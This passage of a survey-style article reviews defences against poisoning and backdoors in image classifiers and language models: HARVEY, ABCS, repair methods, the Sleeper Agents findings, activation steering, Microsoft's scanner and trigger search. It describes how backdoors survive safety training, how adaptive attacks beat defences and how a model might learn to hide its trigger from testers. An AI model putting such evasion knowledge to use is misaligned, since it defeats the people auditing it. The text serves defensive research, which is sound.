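Other defences give no guarantee but need only one or two extra rounds of ordinary training. They rely on the tendency, which researchers have often found in image classifiers, to learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. A trigger is a simple and reliable clue to the label, so a model learns it faster than the difference between a cat and a dog.

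Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use this tendency to build a model that is as badly backdoored as possible, and then use that model to find the poison. Their method, HARVEY, first trains a model normally and picks out the half of the examples that it has learned best. A second model trains on that half and unlearns the rest. Its loss on each example is

L = C(1 − p),

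where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's own label, and C is a constant. HARVEY marks an example as suspicious if L is below C/2, or in other words if p is above one half. It then takes the best-learned half of the suspicious examples and repeats the process, for 20 rounds in all. A last step rescues clean examples that it has marked by mistake, and the developer trains the final model on everything that remains.

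In the main tests, which covered six attacks and three image datasets, HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2%. Poison usually made up 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average but took nearly twice as long as ordinary training. With the larger of two networks, it removed 99.7% of the poison on average, though about a third of the data it discarded was clean.

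Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARVEY against an adaptive attacker, who adds many copies of one clean image so that HARVEY will misidentify the copies as the poison. The attack success rate rose to at most 2.6%, and accuracy fell by a few percentage points because HARVEY discarded more clean images.

These results looked close to perfect, but HARVEY did much worse when the same two researchers tested it on other attacks. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) compared it with a new method, ABCS, on eight attacks, mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence.

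| Attack | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Low Frequency | 39.6% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 75.4% | 5.7% |
| Average of all eight | 15.3% | 1.8% |

HARVEY's results against the Low Frequency attack varied so much across five runs that it must have failed almost completely in some and worked well in others. A developer who tested it only once could have concluded either that it works or that it fails. Earlier researchers had designed the Adaptive Blend attack so that poisoned and clean examples would not separate inside the network.

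ABCS doesn't try to find all the poison. It looks for a smaller set of examples that are almost certainly clean, and uses only those. It measures how unsure the model is about an example by the entropy of its prediction,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. With ten classes, H is about 2.3 for a model that has no idea and about 0.08 for one that is 99% sure. The model becomes sure of poisoned examples early and stays sure, so ABCS averages a rescaled version of H over 40 passes through the data and keeps the examples with the highest averages. Measuring H only once, near the end of training, often let a lot of poison through, because by then the model was sure of nearly everything.

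ABCS kept about 55% of CIFAR-10, and models trained on that subset were about as accurate as models trained on the full dataset. The whole procedure took no longer than ordinary training. Under the Adaptive Blend attack, about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images stayed in the subset, enough for the attack to work occasionally.

Five kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate further. When the attacker poisoned only images that were hard to learn, Adaptive Blend succeeded 11.7% of the time. Giving some of the poisoned images random labels worked best, and one attack that did this succeeded 30% of the time. However, the same change cut that attack's success rate to 71% when no defence was used.

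Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABCS on BERT, an early language model, using poisoned film reviews. With ABCS, attacks triggered by a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, and attacks triggered by sentence structure succeeded 12.7% of the time. These are respectable results, but the test is very different from pretraining a chatbot. ABCS needs dozens of passes through the data, while developers pretrain large models on most documents only once or a few times. ABCS also has more difficulty when less of the data is poisoned, because the model learns the backdoor more slowly and the poisoned examples stand out less. It still kept attack success below 5% when 1% of the data was poisoned, but 1% of a web crawl is far more than most outsiders could supply.

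The assumption about learning speed may also fail for subtle poison. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned lists of numbers had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones, so there was no quickly learned shortcut to look for.

### Repairing a model after training

Repairing a suspect model avoids the cost of retraining it, and works fairly well for small image classifiers. Zhao and Wressnegger tested two existing repair methods on four attacks, and both reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 5%. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases, by up to six percentage points, and both methods needed some images known to be clean.

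Backdoors have proved harder to remove from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write deliberately flawed code when a trigger appeared. They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. This safety training failed to remove the backdoors, as Microsoft notes in describing its own work on the problem. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour from testers.

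Later fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues are consistent with this result, since clean examples removed a backdoor only when they directly contradicted it. Clean reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor whose behavior happens to earn rewards.

Activation steering avoids further training. Someone running an open-weight model adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state while it works,

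h′ = h + a·v,

where h is the state, v is a direction and a is the strength of the push. If some direction corresponded to "the backdoor is active", a push the other way might switch the backdoor off.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built directions from six questions from Anthropic's earlier work on catching sleeper agents, which required no knowledge of the trigger. These directions worked no better than random ones. Any strong push can disturb a backdoor along with everything else the model does, so a method must beat random pushes to show that its chosen direction matters. No single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

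A steering direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block it instead, at least if it was a fixed phrase. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so some reports that steering is harmless may understate the harm.

The failure doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier work, which used the questions to read a model's state, not to change it. A direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehavior.

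A repair that stops a bad behaviour may only hide it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They didn't test backdoor removal, but it could fail in the same way, and an attack success rate of zero on known triggers wouldn't reveal the failure.

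### Scanning a finished model

*Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that developers often release a model's parameters but keep the training data private, so people who download the model have to check it without that data. A substitute dataset, however large, can't replace the original because it won't contain examples of a backdoor that nobody knows about.

Much of the early research on checking finished models came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST prepared collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams built detectors to tell them apart. Some teams analysed the parameters directly, while others used trigger inversion, a search for an input that brings out the hidden behaviour. The programme started with image classifiers and later added language models.

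In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that uses three signals to look for backdoors in open-weight language models. It doesn't need to know in advance what the trigger is or what the backdoor does.

The first is that when a trigger is present, a backdoored model concentrates on the trigger's tokens almost regardless of the rest of the request. Its output also becomes much more predictable. For example, it may have only one response to a request for a poem, which could normally be answered in countless ways.

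The second signal is memorisation. When Microsoft's researchers gave a backdoored model only the special markers that normally structure a conversation, it tended to repeat fragments of its training data, and poisoned examples came up more often than clean ones. Sometimes the fragments included the trigger. The third signal is that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

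The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them by these signals and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It only has to run the model, not train it, so scanning takes fairly little compute. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors the researchers had planted. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but gives no figure for either.

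Microsoft lists several limitations of the scanner. It can't examine a model that is available only through queries. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when the response is open-ended, such as insecure code, which many attackers would want. It may miss triggers that a developer has planted to identify its own model, and nobody has tried it on models that also process images.

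Relying on these signals has two further weaknesses. If an attacker creates a backdoor by editing parameters directly, the model has no poisoned examples to repeat. Triggers may also be imprecise only while a backdoor is new, since further training on clean data made the backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues more precise.

### Searching with and without a suspect

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if the request begins with an instruction to do so. No scanner can identify this rule as harmless without some criterion for harm. Khaddaj and colleagues made a similar point about tennis balls in photographs.

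This seems too strong as a general rule, because Microsoft's scanner found planted triggers without information about their purpose. The scanner relied on other traces those backdoors left, such as memorised poisoned data and unusually fixed answers. Hughes and colleagues are probably right about backdoors that leave no such traces.

Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and gave the defender every advantage except the training data and the trigger, including access to the parameters and knowledge of the attacker's aim. In the main tests, that aim was either to stop the model refusing harmful requests or to change the tone of its answers. Checking the part of the network associated with refusals did not help, because that part looked nearly the same in clean and backdoored models.

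Testing tokens one at a time worked better. The researchers added about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one by one, to harmful requests and counted how often the model answered. In most of the models, the planted trigger was among the most successful. But many other tokens also worked, because the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in general. In one model with 4 billion parameters, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle.

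A standard gradient-based search for effective inputs also found many ways past the model's refusals but never found the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues then measured how much each token changed the model's reliance on the parameters that carry out refusals, and this recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

It was therefore easier to tell that something was wrong with a model than to find out what. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be the full paper behind that work, also found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably exposed the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a company that can choose another model. It is much less useful for "abliterated" models, which would all look suspicious, with or without a backdoor, because their makers removed the refusals on purpose.

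Hughes and colleagues think their backdoors were unrealistically crude because cheap fine-tuning left side effects that a normal audit might notice. For example, scores on one truthfulness test changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A careful attacker would avoid such traces, so the 42% figure is more likely to overstate than understate what this method would achieve in practice.

Triggers that are situations are even harder to find, because there is no string to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as the year being 2028, again knowing the bad behaviour in advance. They searched for internal directions that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret them. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

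Auditors do better when they can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Shone and Dunlap compared the two neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and traits passed on through subliminal learning. The comparison needs a trustworthy base model, because poison added during pretraining is present in both.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable ones can recognise abnormal edits to a model's parameters. A related study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*, found that checks built by agents flagged 91.4% of tampered models and 9.7% of clean ones, without an original for comparison. That is a useful warning for a company vetting one model, but a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 970 false alarms to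 investigate. The checks also covered only one kind of tampering, not backdoors that spread through ordinary training.

The table compares these defences with the main ones from earlier sections. The last column matters most for a defence without a proof, because HARVEY's results show how quickly a good score can collapse when the attack changes.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Catches | Misses | Main cost | Adaptive attacker tried? |
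|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Tampering with data or models | Files altered after publication | Poison already present, hijacked publishers | Rejects some harmless changes | Real attackers obtained valid signatures in 2026 |
| Data screening (TraceGuard) | Data poisoning | 98.4% of poison on average | One attack at shares below 5% | 5.4% of clean data | Yes; recall fell to 1% in one case |
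| Partition and vote | Data poisoning | Any poison up to the certified amount | Larger amounts, close votes | Weaker models, all of which must run for each answer | Not needed within the certified amount |
| HARVEY | Backdoors in image classifiers | Six attacks, to below 2% success | Adaptive Blend, at 75% success | Nearly double the training time | Yes, one; at most 2.6% success |
| ABCS | Backdoors in small classifiers | Eight attacks, to 1.8% success on average | Some poison with random labels | Leaves out nearly half of the data | Yes, five kinds; up to 30% success |
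| Fine-tuning against the behaviour | Known backdoor behaviour | A switch from English to German | Behaviour that nobody suspects | A few thousand examples | No |
| Steering without the trigger | Backdoors in open-weight models | Nothing beyond what random pushes achieve | Most backdoors | Worse written answers | It failed against ordinary backdoors |
| Microsoft's scanner | Backdoors in open-weight models | Triggers with a fixed response | Closed models, many open-ended responses | Access to the model's files | None described |
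| Trigger search (Hughes and colleagues) | Backdoors with a known aim | 42% of triggers | The rest, and probably subtler triggers | Access to the parameters | The benchmark includes a backdoor built to evade detection |
| Filters on retrieved documents | Retrieval poisoning | Poison that repeats the user's question | 76% of poison without the question, for RAGuard | Some clean documents | Yes; 97.7% of poison passed one filter |
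| Account monitoring | Query attacks | Large, coordinated copying | A few attempts from each of many accounts | Flags some legitimate research | Real attackers replaced banned accounts |
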